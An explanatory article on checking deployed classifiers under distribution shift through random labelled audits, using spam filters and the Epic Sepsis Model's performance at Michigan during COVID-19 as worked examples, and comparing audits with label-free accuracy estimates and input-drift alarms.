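# Ongoing labelling and human review as the fallback safeguard for classifiers whose populations shift

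## Populations that shift, and what a labelled sample can tell

Ongoing labelling checks a machine-learning system while people are using it. Staff sample the system's recent outputs, human reviewers decide what the right outputs would have been, and the share of mistakes in the sample serves as an estimate of the share in all the system's outputs. Engineers fall back on this method when no one can guarantee that a system that did well in testing will do equally well on later inputs.

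The systems in question are classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, and a spam filter, which sorts each email into "spam" or "legitimate", is about the simplest example. A label is the category that people take as correct for an input, whether a reviewer supplied it or a later event revealed it. Developers train the classifier on labelled examples and hold some back. The held-back examples are the test set, and comparing the filter's outputs with their labels gives counts like these, for an invented filter and 1,000 messages:

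| | Filter output: spam | Filter output: legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: spam | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Label: legitimate | 25 | 475 | 500 |

Accuracy is the share of all outputs that match the labels (925 of 1,000, or 92.5 percent). The error rate is the remaining 7.5 percent. Sensitivity is the share of real spam that the filter catches (450 of 500, or 90 percent), and specificity is the share of legitimate mail that it lets through (475 of 500, or 95 percent). Precision is the share of messages marked as spam that really are spam (450 of 475, or just under 95 percent).

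All four numbers are useful because some errors do more harm than others, and because some of the numbers can change while others stay the same. A missed spam message is a slight irritation, but a legitimate message deleted without trace can be a disaster, which is why Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, called accuracy an unrealistic and misleading yardstick for spam filters. If the same filter runs on a mailbox where only 10 percent of the mail is spam, then out of 1,000 messages it catches 90 of the 100 spam messages and blocks 45 of the 900 legitimate ones. Sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but accuracy rises to 94.5 percent and precision falls to 67 percent, so one in three blocked messages is legitimate.

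The drop is steep for very rare categories. *The First Positive* works through a medical test for a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. Every positive result is real if the test never errs, but only 4.9 percent are real if it gives a false alarm for just 1 in 13,000 healthy people.

### Three ways for a population to move

The mailbox with less spam has a different deployment population, which is the set of inputs the classifier receives in use. A distribution shift is any difference between that population and the one the training or test data came from. Researchers group shifts by which part of the statistics changes. In the notation used here, x is an input, y is its label, and P is the probability of each.

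Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Suppose the owner of the mailbox changes jobs and starts to receive invoices and shipping notices instead of seminar announcements. Any particular message is as likely to be spam as it was before, but many more messages are now of a kind that was rare in the filter's training data, and the filter may classify them poorly.

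Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Spam becomes more or less common, but the content of spam and of legitimate mail doesn't change. The 10 percent mailbox was an example, and real swings can be large. Fawcett combined one archive's spam counts for 2002 with legitimate mail he had saved himself, and estimated that the weekly spam share ranged from about 67 to 99 percent. In another user's one-month trial, the daily share ranged from 32 to 90 percent.

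In concept drift, P(y | x) itself changes. Words like "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak evidence of spam before the "Nigerian money" scam became common, then strong evidence until arrests made the scam rarer. Spammers also cause drift on purpose by splitting up tell-tale words with stray punctuation and padding their messages with ordinary English to make spam indistinguishable from legitimate mail.

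*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of the same three patterns in hospitals: changing patient demographics as a covariate shift, seasonal flu as a label shift, and new medical guidelines as a source of concept drift. The paper reserves "concept drift" for cases where the mix of inputs stays the same, but many people use the term for any change in P(y | x), and real populations rarely change in only one way at a time. Covariate shift and label shift can also both hold when the input fully determines the label, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes.

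Each kind of shift permits a different repair. Under pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so anyone who knows the new spam share can work out the new precision, as above. That calculation does not work under concept drift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) describes as hard to adapt to because the relation between input and label has changed in an unknown way. An operator usually does not know which kind of shift has occurred. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind covariate shift, an unchanged P(y | x), typically cannot be verified in practice without an explicit test.

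### When nobody can vouch for the new population

The most cautious option is to use the classifier only on the population where it passed its test. A company could, for example, run the filter only for the department that supplied the test messages. The other departments would then lose the benefit of the filter. The restriction also offers less protection than it seems to, because one department's mail changes from month to month even when there are no new users.

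Developers can instead broaden the training data, using altered copies of examples or data from many sources, so that fewer populations are new to the classifier. This often helps, but Lin and Lee (2025) point out in *Monitor and Recover*, a short paper on learned components in physical systems such as vehicles, that a system could always encounter a distribution its training did not account for.

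A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is low or the input looks unfamiliar, leaving the decision to a person. Lin and Lee list the drawbacks. Needless flags wear people out, and over-cautious medical monitors have produced alarm fatigue that endangers patients. If no person is available, nothing happens when the classifier abstains. A worse problem is that the confidence score comes from the same model whose reliability is in doubt. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested abstention on synthetic data and on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. As the shift grew, accuracy on the cases the classifier did decide fell further below the best attainable level. Low confidence no longer identified the hard cases, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong".

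Adaptation means updating the classifier for the new population. It can work well, but doing it dependably tends to require labels from that population. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a safety classifier on 100 episodes of drift, allowing up to four repair attempts per episode and 300 reviewed labels per attempt. Repair succeeded in 79 episodes. Without the label limit it succeeded in 87, and the other 13 could not be repaired at any sample size the data allowed. In that design, labelling starts only after an alarm, so an episode without an alarm produces no labels and nobody can confirm that the drift was harmless. Someone also has to check that an update helped, so *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) counts the labels used to choose a change and those used to judge its effect against a single label budget, the number of items that people can review in a given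 period.

Because labels arrive late or never, many operators track statistics of the incoming data and react when these change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) calls this practice common, but notes that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. *MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) adds that input drift is neither sufficient nor necessary for a loss of accuracy, since a model may handle new inputs well, and P(y | x) can change while the inputs look the same. A policy that asks for labels only after an input alarm can therefore miss a loss of accuracy.

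A random audit is a review of outputs drawn by chance with known probabilities, including outputs that nobody flagged. It needs no assumption about the kind of shift because the sample comes from the deployment population itself. If each of this week's outputs has the same chance of selection, the expected share of errors in the sample equals the share of errors in the week. This holds whether the mail changed in topic, in spam share or in the meaning of its words, because the audit uses no result from the old population. Every label-free estimate does rely on something carried over from that population, and Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no such estimate can work in general without an assumption about the shift or the classifier.

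Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reach the same division in a related problem, where a classifier returns a short list of plausible categories and must be reliable for each category separately. In general, old labels and unlimited unlabelled inputs from the new population are not enough to set the right cut-offs, but a labelled audit of the new population is, however the two populations differ. When a category has too few labels, their procedure includes it in every list, which meets the reliability requirement but makes the lists useless for that category. Label-free methods could still work where there are good grounds to assume a particular kind of shift.

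Garg and colleagues call fresh labels the straightforward way to assess a model after a shift, but they set them aside because they are prohibitively expensive and slow to collect, especially when the population keeps shifting. It therefore matters how much one can learn from a modest number of labels.

### The arithmetic of a random audit

Say reviewers check 400 randomly drawn outputs and find 12 errors. The estimated error rate p is 12/400, or 3 percent. For a sample of n items the usual 95 percent confidence interval is

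p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which comes to 3 percent plus or minus about 1.7 points, or 1.3 to 4.7 percent. "95 percent" describes the method: across many repetitions of the whole exercise, about 95 in 100 such intervals should contain the true rate. The size of the population hardly enters. A sample of 400 is about as informative about 40 million messages as about 40,000.

This textbook formula is weak when the error rate is low, as it is for a good classifier. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, describes how its intervals contain the true value less often than they should when the sample is small or the true proportion is near 0 or 1. The formula can also give impossible values. One error in 50 gives 2 percent plus or minus 3.9 points, a range that includes negative error rates. *Confidence intervals*, a handbook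 page from NIST, the US standards institute, presents the Wilson interval as a remedy. This interval contains every rate that a standard test would not reject given the data, and it never drops below zero. For 12 errors in 400, it runs from 1.7 to 5.2 percent, which is a little higher than the textbook interval and extends further above the observed 3 percent than below it.

When a sample contains no errors, the textbook formula gives an error rate of 0 percent, plus or minus 0. A more useful upper bound is the error rate at which a clean sample would still have a 5 percent chance of occurring. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting that to 5 percent gives p of roughly 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications,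 for series of more than 30 patients. By the same rule, 300 reviewed outputs with no errors put the error rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. A filter that handles 100,000 messages a week could pass that audit and still make close to 1,000 mistakes a week.

More precise estimates also need many more labels. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many, and narrowing an estimate of 3 percent from plus or minus 1.7 points to plus or minus half a point takes about 4,500 in total. A change in the error rate is harder to detect than the rate itself is to estimate. A rise in the true rate from 3 to 5 percent means two thirds more errors, but even if two samples of 400 showed exactly those rates, chance could readily explain the difference.

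A random sample gives the least precise error estimates for rare categories. In the mailbox with 10 percent spam, 400 random messages contain about 40 spam messages. If the filter missed 4 of the 40, the Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from 4 to 23 percent. The overall error rate can still look fine because it depends mostly on the common category. Dolin and colleagues warn that averages hide decline in particular groups of patients in the same way. Operators can sample some outputs more heavily than others and correct for it afterwards. Marsigli, at Amazon, develops this approach for tight label budgets and very low error rates in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026).

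### What the audit takes for granted

These calculations depend on the sample being random. User complaints can't replace a random sample, because users notice spam in the inbox but rarely look for real mail in the spam folder. A filter that blocks too much will therefore draw few complaints about its worst errors. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on expert workshops and a literature review, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) record a participant's similar worry that most people ignore pop-up surveys and mainly unhappy people answer them. An audit of the filter has to sample mail from both the inbox and the spam folder.

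An audit also assumes that its reviewers are reliable. If the filter's true error rate is 1 percent and reviewers mislabel 2 percent of messages at random, the audit will show an error rate of about 3 percent, mostly from the reviewers' mistakes. Mistakes that hide the filter's errors are harder to notice. If a well-forged message fools both the filter and the reviewer, the audit counts it as correctly classified. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, tells readers of a report of zero events to ask how thorough the search for them was. The same question applies when reviewers find no errors in 300 outputs.

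A labelled sample can also mislead if the population changes while the sample is being collected. Suppose staff spread the sample evenly over four weeks, and the filter's error rate is 3 percent for the first three and 12 percent in the last. The audit will give an error rate near 5 percent, which is correct as an average for the month but far too low for the filter today. An audit can describe the present only if the population holds roughly steady within the sampling window. Ginart and colleagues state that with no limit on how the population changes over time, no labelling strategy can guarantee reasonable performance. Their own analysis limits how far the population may move from one input to the next, on the grounds that many real drifts take days or weeks while systems process hundreds or thousands of inputs an hour. An audit therefore works without knowledge of the kind of shift, but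 only if there is some limit on its speed. Shorter windows leave less time for the population to change, but each contains fewer labels, so the margins of error widen.

Even a perfect audit only measures errors that the classifier has already made. At 100,000 messages a week and a 3 percent error rate, the filter makes about 3,000 mistakes, and the reviewers of 400 messages have found 12 of them. They can correct those 12, but the others remain, and the filter will make about 3,000 more next week unless somebody changes the threshold, retrains it or switches it off. That step is easy to leave out of a plan. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 percent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues report found it unclear what people were supposed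 to do after monitoring detected an anomaly.

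## A hospital sepsis alert during the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its automatic sepsis alerts because nurses were getting too many. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients within weeks, and nobody had recent labels to check whether the alerts had become less accurate or only more frequent.

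### A score every fifteen minutes

The warnings came from the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, a vendor of electronic patient records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and turns the total into a risk score. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Each hospital picks the threshold at which a score triggers an alert, so in use the model is a classifier with two categories, "alert" and "no alert". In *DEPLOYR*, an account of how Stanford connects its own models to Epic's software, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) describe how a result can appear in a column of the patient list, arrive as a message, or interrupt the clinician with a pop-up.

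The best-known test of the first version used data from before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, went back through the records of 27,697 adults at Michigan, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Their label for sepsis combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. With the alert threshold at 6, their results give these counts:

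| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Label: no sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The alert went off in 18 percent of all stays, with a sensitivity of 33 percent and a precision of 12 percent. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and a warning could have made the most difference for them.

The researchers also reported the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Michigan's figure as 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive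 power* reports that Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters. A shortage of training data is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lower figure.

Epic objected that Michigan had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. It also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4 percent reduction in sepsis mortality, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Epic is right about the threshold, but this does little to answer the criticism, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

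Epic and the Michigan researchers also used different labels. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms, but considered its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, and a later Michigan study concluded that the model was picking up on tests and treatments that patients had already received. Donna Tjandra, who co-wrote the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that a model can look strong on data from after doctors suspect sepsis, when it is of little use to them.

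### Fewer patients, more alerts

When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals cancelled elective surgery and the patients who remained were sicker. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts at four health systems, including Michigan, with at most one alert per patient per day. It aligned the hospitals' timelines by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

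| Weeks from first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the rise in the last column comes from the drop in patient numbers. If the patients who stayed away would never have set off alerts, the original 953 alerts would have come from 14 percent of the remaining 6,634 patients. The rest of the rise, from 14 to 21 percent, comes from a 43 percent increase in the number of alerts. Michigan paused the system between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization because of the nurses' reports.

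Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the extra alerts spurious. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that made the decision, and they write that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, a change in what the same fever indicates. But Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they allow that the alerts may have been right. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2 percent of hospitalizations with a positive test at five Massachusetts hospitals. An alert on such a patient is correct if the label is "sepsis" but not if it is "bacterial sepsis".

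Switching the system off was still defensible. Many hospital routines for sepsis assume a bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could lead staff to follow the wrong routine when they had no time to spare. But the decision rested on the number of alerts, which can be counted without labels.

### The labels that were missing

Reviewers could have found the model's older weakness quickly by reading 500 charts. In the 2018–2019 data, Michigan had about 120 hospital stays a day, 22 of them with an alert. Suppose clinicians had sampled 100 stays with an alert and 400 without one, and recorded from the charts whether each patient had sepsis. On the figures above, they would expect about 12 cases among the stays with an alert and 22 among the others. Weighting each chart by the number of stays it represents (about 70 for a chart with an alert, 79 for one without) gives an estimate that the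 alert missed 67 percent of sepsis cases. The margin of error is wide, roughly 51 to 80 percent, but even at the low end the alert missed about as many cases as it caught.

A single week of admissions would supply that sample. The reviewers would then wait for the patients' illnesses to run their course and spend 125 hours reviewing the charts, assuming 15 minutes each. The actual Michigan validation was much slower. Its data ended in October 2019, and its results came out in June 2021, 14 months after the hospital had switched the alerts off.

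The pandemic shift was harder to detect with labels. If an alert's precision had dropped from 12 to 6 percent, reviewers would have needed about 350 alerted patients from before the change and 350 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. Two weeks after the first case, the 24 hospitals averaged 43 alerts a day each, so a typical hospital would have needed more than a week to collect the later 350, plus time for the diagnoses to become final. Reviewers would probably have had an answer no sooner than the nurses complained. But the committee would have learned whether the alerts were wrong, and reviews of patients without alerts could have shown whether the system was now missing more bacterial sepsis.

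Besides whether a patient had sepsis, the reviewers would have needed to record its cause, since treatment depends on it, and when the team first suspected it, since an alert after that adds little. They would also have needed to work without seeing the alert, which might have swayed them. This work takes clinical training, and the people who had it were busy in the spring of 2020. In their detailed checklist, Finlayson and colleagues ask a governance committee to monitor accuracy and frontline staff to flag odd behaviour, but they assign nobody to read charts.

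Software can do some of the labelling. Corbin and colleagues run programs that store each prediction and later look up what happened to the patient, for example whether a discharged patient came back within 30 days. For slow outcomes, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests tracking an outcome that is known sooner, such as 5-day survival when the model predicts 30-day survival. Automatic look-up works well for a clear-cut outcome like readmission but is less reliable for sepsis, which has several competing definitions.

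### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a rebuilt model that combines many decision trees and that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. Precision remained low, and at thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of alerted patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

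To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so neither could have used the other's threshold. The old version's performance also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that its AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. It did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Hospitals therefore need local labels even in years without a shift like the pandemic. They still need them for the old version too, because more than 100 organizations were using it in August 2025.

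Results also vary with the definition of the label. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that the second version's accuracy and lead time varied considerably across definitions. The time window also affects the results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the first version in two county emergency departments. The model issued an alert in 41 percent of the encounters with sepsis, but its sensitivity was only 14.7 percent with a six-hour window.

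### When the treatment changes the label

Doctors act on alerts, and their treatment distorts these labels even when the definition is agreed and the reviewer is careful. Suppose a model predicts septic shock, an especially dangerous form of sepsis, and flags 100 of 1,000 patients. With ordinary care, 40 of the 100 would go into shock, and so would 10 of the other 900, so precision is 40 percent and sensitivity is 80 percent. If doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent 30 of the 40 cases, the records will contain 10 cases of shock among the flagged patients and 10 among the rest. Precision will then appear to be 10 percent and sensitivity 50 percent. The model has not changed, and the hospital would be wrong to switch it off.

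Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a published model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate. They assumed that alerts led to extra treatment, which sometimes worked, and they changed the patients' outcomes to match. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the measured AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. An AUC below 0.5 means that the patients who deteriorated tended to have lower scores than those who stayed well.

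*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) raises the possibility that low figures like Michigan's partly reflect a helpful alert, one that led to treatment that prevented sepsis. This can hardly be the main explanation. The 1,709 missed patients had no alert, so no alert can have changed their treatment. For the true sensitivity to be even 60 percent, alerts would have had to prevent about 1,700 further cases of sepsis in under eleven months, twice the number the system was recorded as catching.

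The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome, the poor outcome may follow. A sepsis alert can help to create its own label. The definition of sepsis in the 2026 validation at four health systems requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version, which is some reassurance. But all four sites had already been using the old alerts, so the comparison cannot show how alerts had been affecting the labels before the switch.

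The cleanest labels come from a silent trial before launch, in which the model runs but nobody sees its output. After launch, a hospital could hide the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, much as the payments company Stripe lets through some payments it would normally block. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically difficult, because once doctors rely on an alert, hiding it may put those patients at risk.

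### Watching only the untreated

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose a way to monitor models that predict what would happen under standard care, without hiding the predictions from anyone. Extra treatment obscures that outcome only in the patients who get it, so the method uses the "untreated" patients, who receive only standard care.

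Untreated patients are unrepresentative because most have low scores. Their mix of scores also changes whenever doctors trust the model more or less, so the overall error rate among them can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients with the same score. If 20 percent of untreated patients with a certain score used to have the outcome and 35 percent do now, something other than the mix of scores has changed.

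That conclusion carries over to all patients under either of two assumptions. Write q for the score, A = 1 for extra treatment and A = 0 for none, and Y(0) = 1 if the patient would have the outcome under standard care. One assumption is that treated and untreated patients with the same score face the same underlying risk:

P(Y(0) = 1 | q, A = 1) = P(Y(0) = 1 | q, A = 0)

It fails if doctors act on something the model doesn't know, such as how ill a patient looks. The method can take account of such factors if someone records them. The alternative assumption lets doctors pick out the sicker patients, as long as the resulting gap h(q) stays constant over time:

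P(Y(0) = 1 | q) − P(Y(0) = 1 | q, A = 0) = h(q)

Suppose the risk is 30 percent among all patients with a certain score but 20 percent among the untreated ones, because doctors treat those who look worst. If the risk among the untreated rises to 35 percent and the gap is still 10 points, the risk among all patients with that score must have risen to 45 percent. The hospital can detect this rise without knowing the size of the gap.

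The alarm uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It essentially subtracts the expected risk from each untreated patient's outcome (1 or 0) and adds up the differences. These tend to cancel out until a shift makes them accumulate in one direction. The alarm sounds when the sum over some series of consecutive patients exceeds a limit. That limit is set using simulations without any shift, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays near a chosen level.

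Feng and colleagues replayed the records of 2,434 surgical patients from 2018 onwards through a model that predicts nausea after an operation. Monitoring began in December 2019 and the alarm sounded in late 2020, though the shift appears from the chart to have started in May. The detection delay, the time between a harmful shift and the alarm, was around half a year, compared with less than a month for Michigan's nurses.

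The method works less well when doctors rely heavily on the model. If they treat nearly everyone with a high score, few high-scoring patients remain to observe. In simulations where the shift mainly affected high-risk patients, the group a sepsis alert is meant to identify, the alarm came much later. The constant-gap assumption can also fail. When the researchers simulated a change in treatment habits at the same moment as the shift, the chance of detection fell by 30 percent. They consider that coincidence unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model got worse. It is more likely in a pandemic, which changes patients and treatment together. In the nausea example, the anesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, which the researchers list as a possible cause of the alarm.

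The method also detects only that something has changed, and gives no estimate of the model's current accuracy. Ansari and colleagues try to supply one by adding back the outcomes that the alerts prevented. Their formula for precision is

P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

where A now stands for an alert, D for the recorded outcome, and CE for the effect of the model on the overall rate of the outcome. In the invented example above, the recorded precision is 0.10, the model lowers the rate of shock by 0.03, and 0.10 of patients have an alert. The result is 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40, the correct figure. The difficulty is in finding CE. That requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, free of hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, which no one can verify from the data. The formula also assumes one prediction per patient, and Epic's model makes one every 15 minutes.

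### What hospitals do after launch

No solid count exists of the hospitals that keep checking clinical AI once it is in use. The nearest recent figures come from interviews with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026, reported in TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*. Of the organizations that had deployed AI from outside vendors, 92 percent evaluated it, but only 44 percent of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. The 92 percent is not a rate of monitoring after launch, because some leaders used "validation" to mean checking accuracy and drift over time, while others meant making sure that a workflow functions.

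*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. None of the studies reported a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, though some of the hospitals may have had one and not written about it.

Labour is a large part of the problem. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. If each new feature needed a 500-chart audit like the one sketched above, staff would have to review at least 6,000 more charts every month. Many features will need far less review, or a different kind of check. Mount Sinai in New York, which has more than 100 live uses, has a dedicated team that tests its higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards.

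## Attempts to estimate accuracy without labels

Reviewing patient charts to check dozens of AI classifiers takes more staff time than most hospitals can spare. The classifiers' inputs and outputs take almost no effort to collect, and researchers have developed many ways to estimate accuracy from them. These methods typically use the classifier, a labelled sample from the old population and unlabelled inputs from the new one. The estimates can be good, but only for some kinds of shift.

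### Two answers from the same data

Garg and colleagues showed when accuracy on a new population can be determined from unlimited labelled data from the old population and unlimited unlabelled data from the new one. With these data, an operator would know exactly how inputs and labels go together in the old population, P(x, y), and how common each input is in the new one, P(x). The accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new population is then identifiable, meaning that the known facts fit only one value, if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(y | x) there.

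If only one P(y | x) is possible, the operator can calculate the classifier's chance of error on each input and average over the new population. But suppose a spam filter starts to receive a new kind of newsletter that could be 90 percent spam or 10 percent spam. If the filter lets the newsletters through, it is wrong about 90 percent of them in the first case and 10 percent in the second. Its inputs and outputs are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only those will give the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one case. The proof constructs a classifier with this problem for any two versions of P(y | x) that differ. A particular classifier may happen to be equally accurate under both, but the operator can't rely on this.

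Assuming either covariate shift or label shift removes the ambiguity. Under covariate shift, the old P(y | x) still applies, as long as the new inputs fall within the range of the old ones. Under label shift, the operator can work out from the new inputs how common each category has become. But the two assumptions give different error rates for the same data, so no single method can work for every kind of shift.

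Consider a classifier that flags cases for attention. In the old population 10 percent of cases are positive, sensitivity is 80 percent and specificity is 90 percent. The classifier therefore flags 8 percent of all cases correctly and 9 percent wrongly, or 17 percent in total. One month it flags 31 percent. If the cause is label shift, sensitivity and specificity still hold, and the new share of positives, π, has to satisfy

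0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.31

which gives π = 0.3. Alternatively, a flag may mean exactly what it did before, and the classifier simply receives more cases of the kind it flags. This is a simple form of covariate shift. In that case 47 percent of flagged cases are positive, as in the old population, and so are 2.4 percent of the others.

| Per 1,000 cases | Old population | New, under label shift | New, if a flag means the same |
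|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, positive | 80 | 240 | 146 |
| Flagged, negative | 90 | 70 | 164 |
| Not flagged, positive | 20 | 60 | 17 |
| Not flagged, negative | 810 | 630 | 673 |
| Precision | 47% | 77% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 87% | 82% |

The operator would want to respond differently in the two cases, because under label shift there are three times as many positives to deal with, while in the last column false alarms have nearly doubled. Michigan's sepsis committee was in a similar position when its alerts multiplied.

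Reviewers can test the two explanations by labelling a small random sample of flagged cases. Among 100 such cases, they should find about 77 positives under label shift (between 69 and 86 in 95 percent of samples), but only about 47 if a flagged case is as likely to be positive as before (between 37 and 57). If they used a cut-off halfway between 47 and 77, they would choose the wrong explanation about once in 1,000 times. If they found only 20 positives, neither explanation would fit, but the operator would still have an estimate of the precision. To estimate accuracy, the operator would also need labels for a sample of unflagged cases.

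Real shifts often combine covariate shift and label shift. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) assume that the labels and a few features change together while the other features keep their old relation to both. In their example, more customers cancel a service in some states and fewer in others, but those who cancel in any given state resemble those who cancelled there before. On real datasets with natural shifts, their method reduced the estimation error by up to 66 percent compared with standard approaches. The assumption covers more situations than pure label shift does, but it may not hold in a given case.

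### Alarms on the inputs

Input-drift tests compare a reference sample of old inputs with a batch of new ones and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. They do not estimate accuracy. In one common version, the operator trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If it does clearly better than chance on examples it has not seen, the populations differ. Other tests calculate a distance between the two samples, then shuffle old and new inputs together repeatedly to see how large that distance gets by chance.

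A single daily drift test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate has a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, and many operators test dozens of features separately. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring with several detectors. The population stability index, a popular measure that sorts values into bins and adds up the changes in each bin's share, gave frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 inputs. Using a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests made false alarms much rarer, but often caused detectors to miss real drift.

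No choice of threshold lets a label-free monitor detect pure concept drift, in which P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that a label-free statistic is a function T(x) of the inputs, so its distribution stays the same if P(x) does. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) demonstrated this on fraud data. The researchers left the inputs alone and switched more and more labels from fraud to legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate had fallen from 3.6 to 0.2 percent. A monitor that combined several label-free signals raised no alarm in any of the five periods. This result was almost certain because the monitor's inputs had not changed, so the experiment illustrates the limit more than it tests it.

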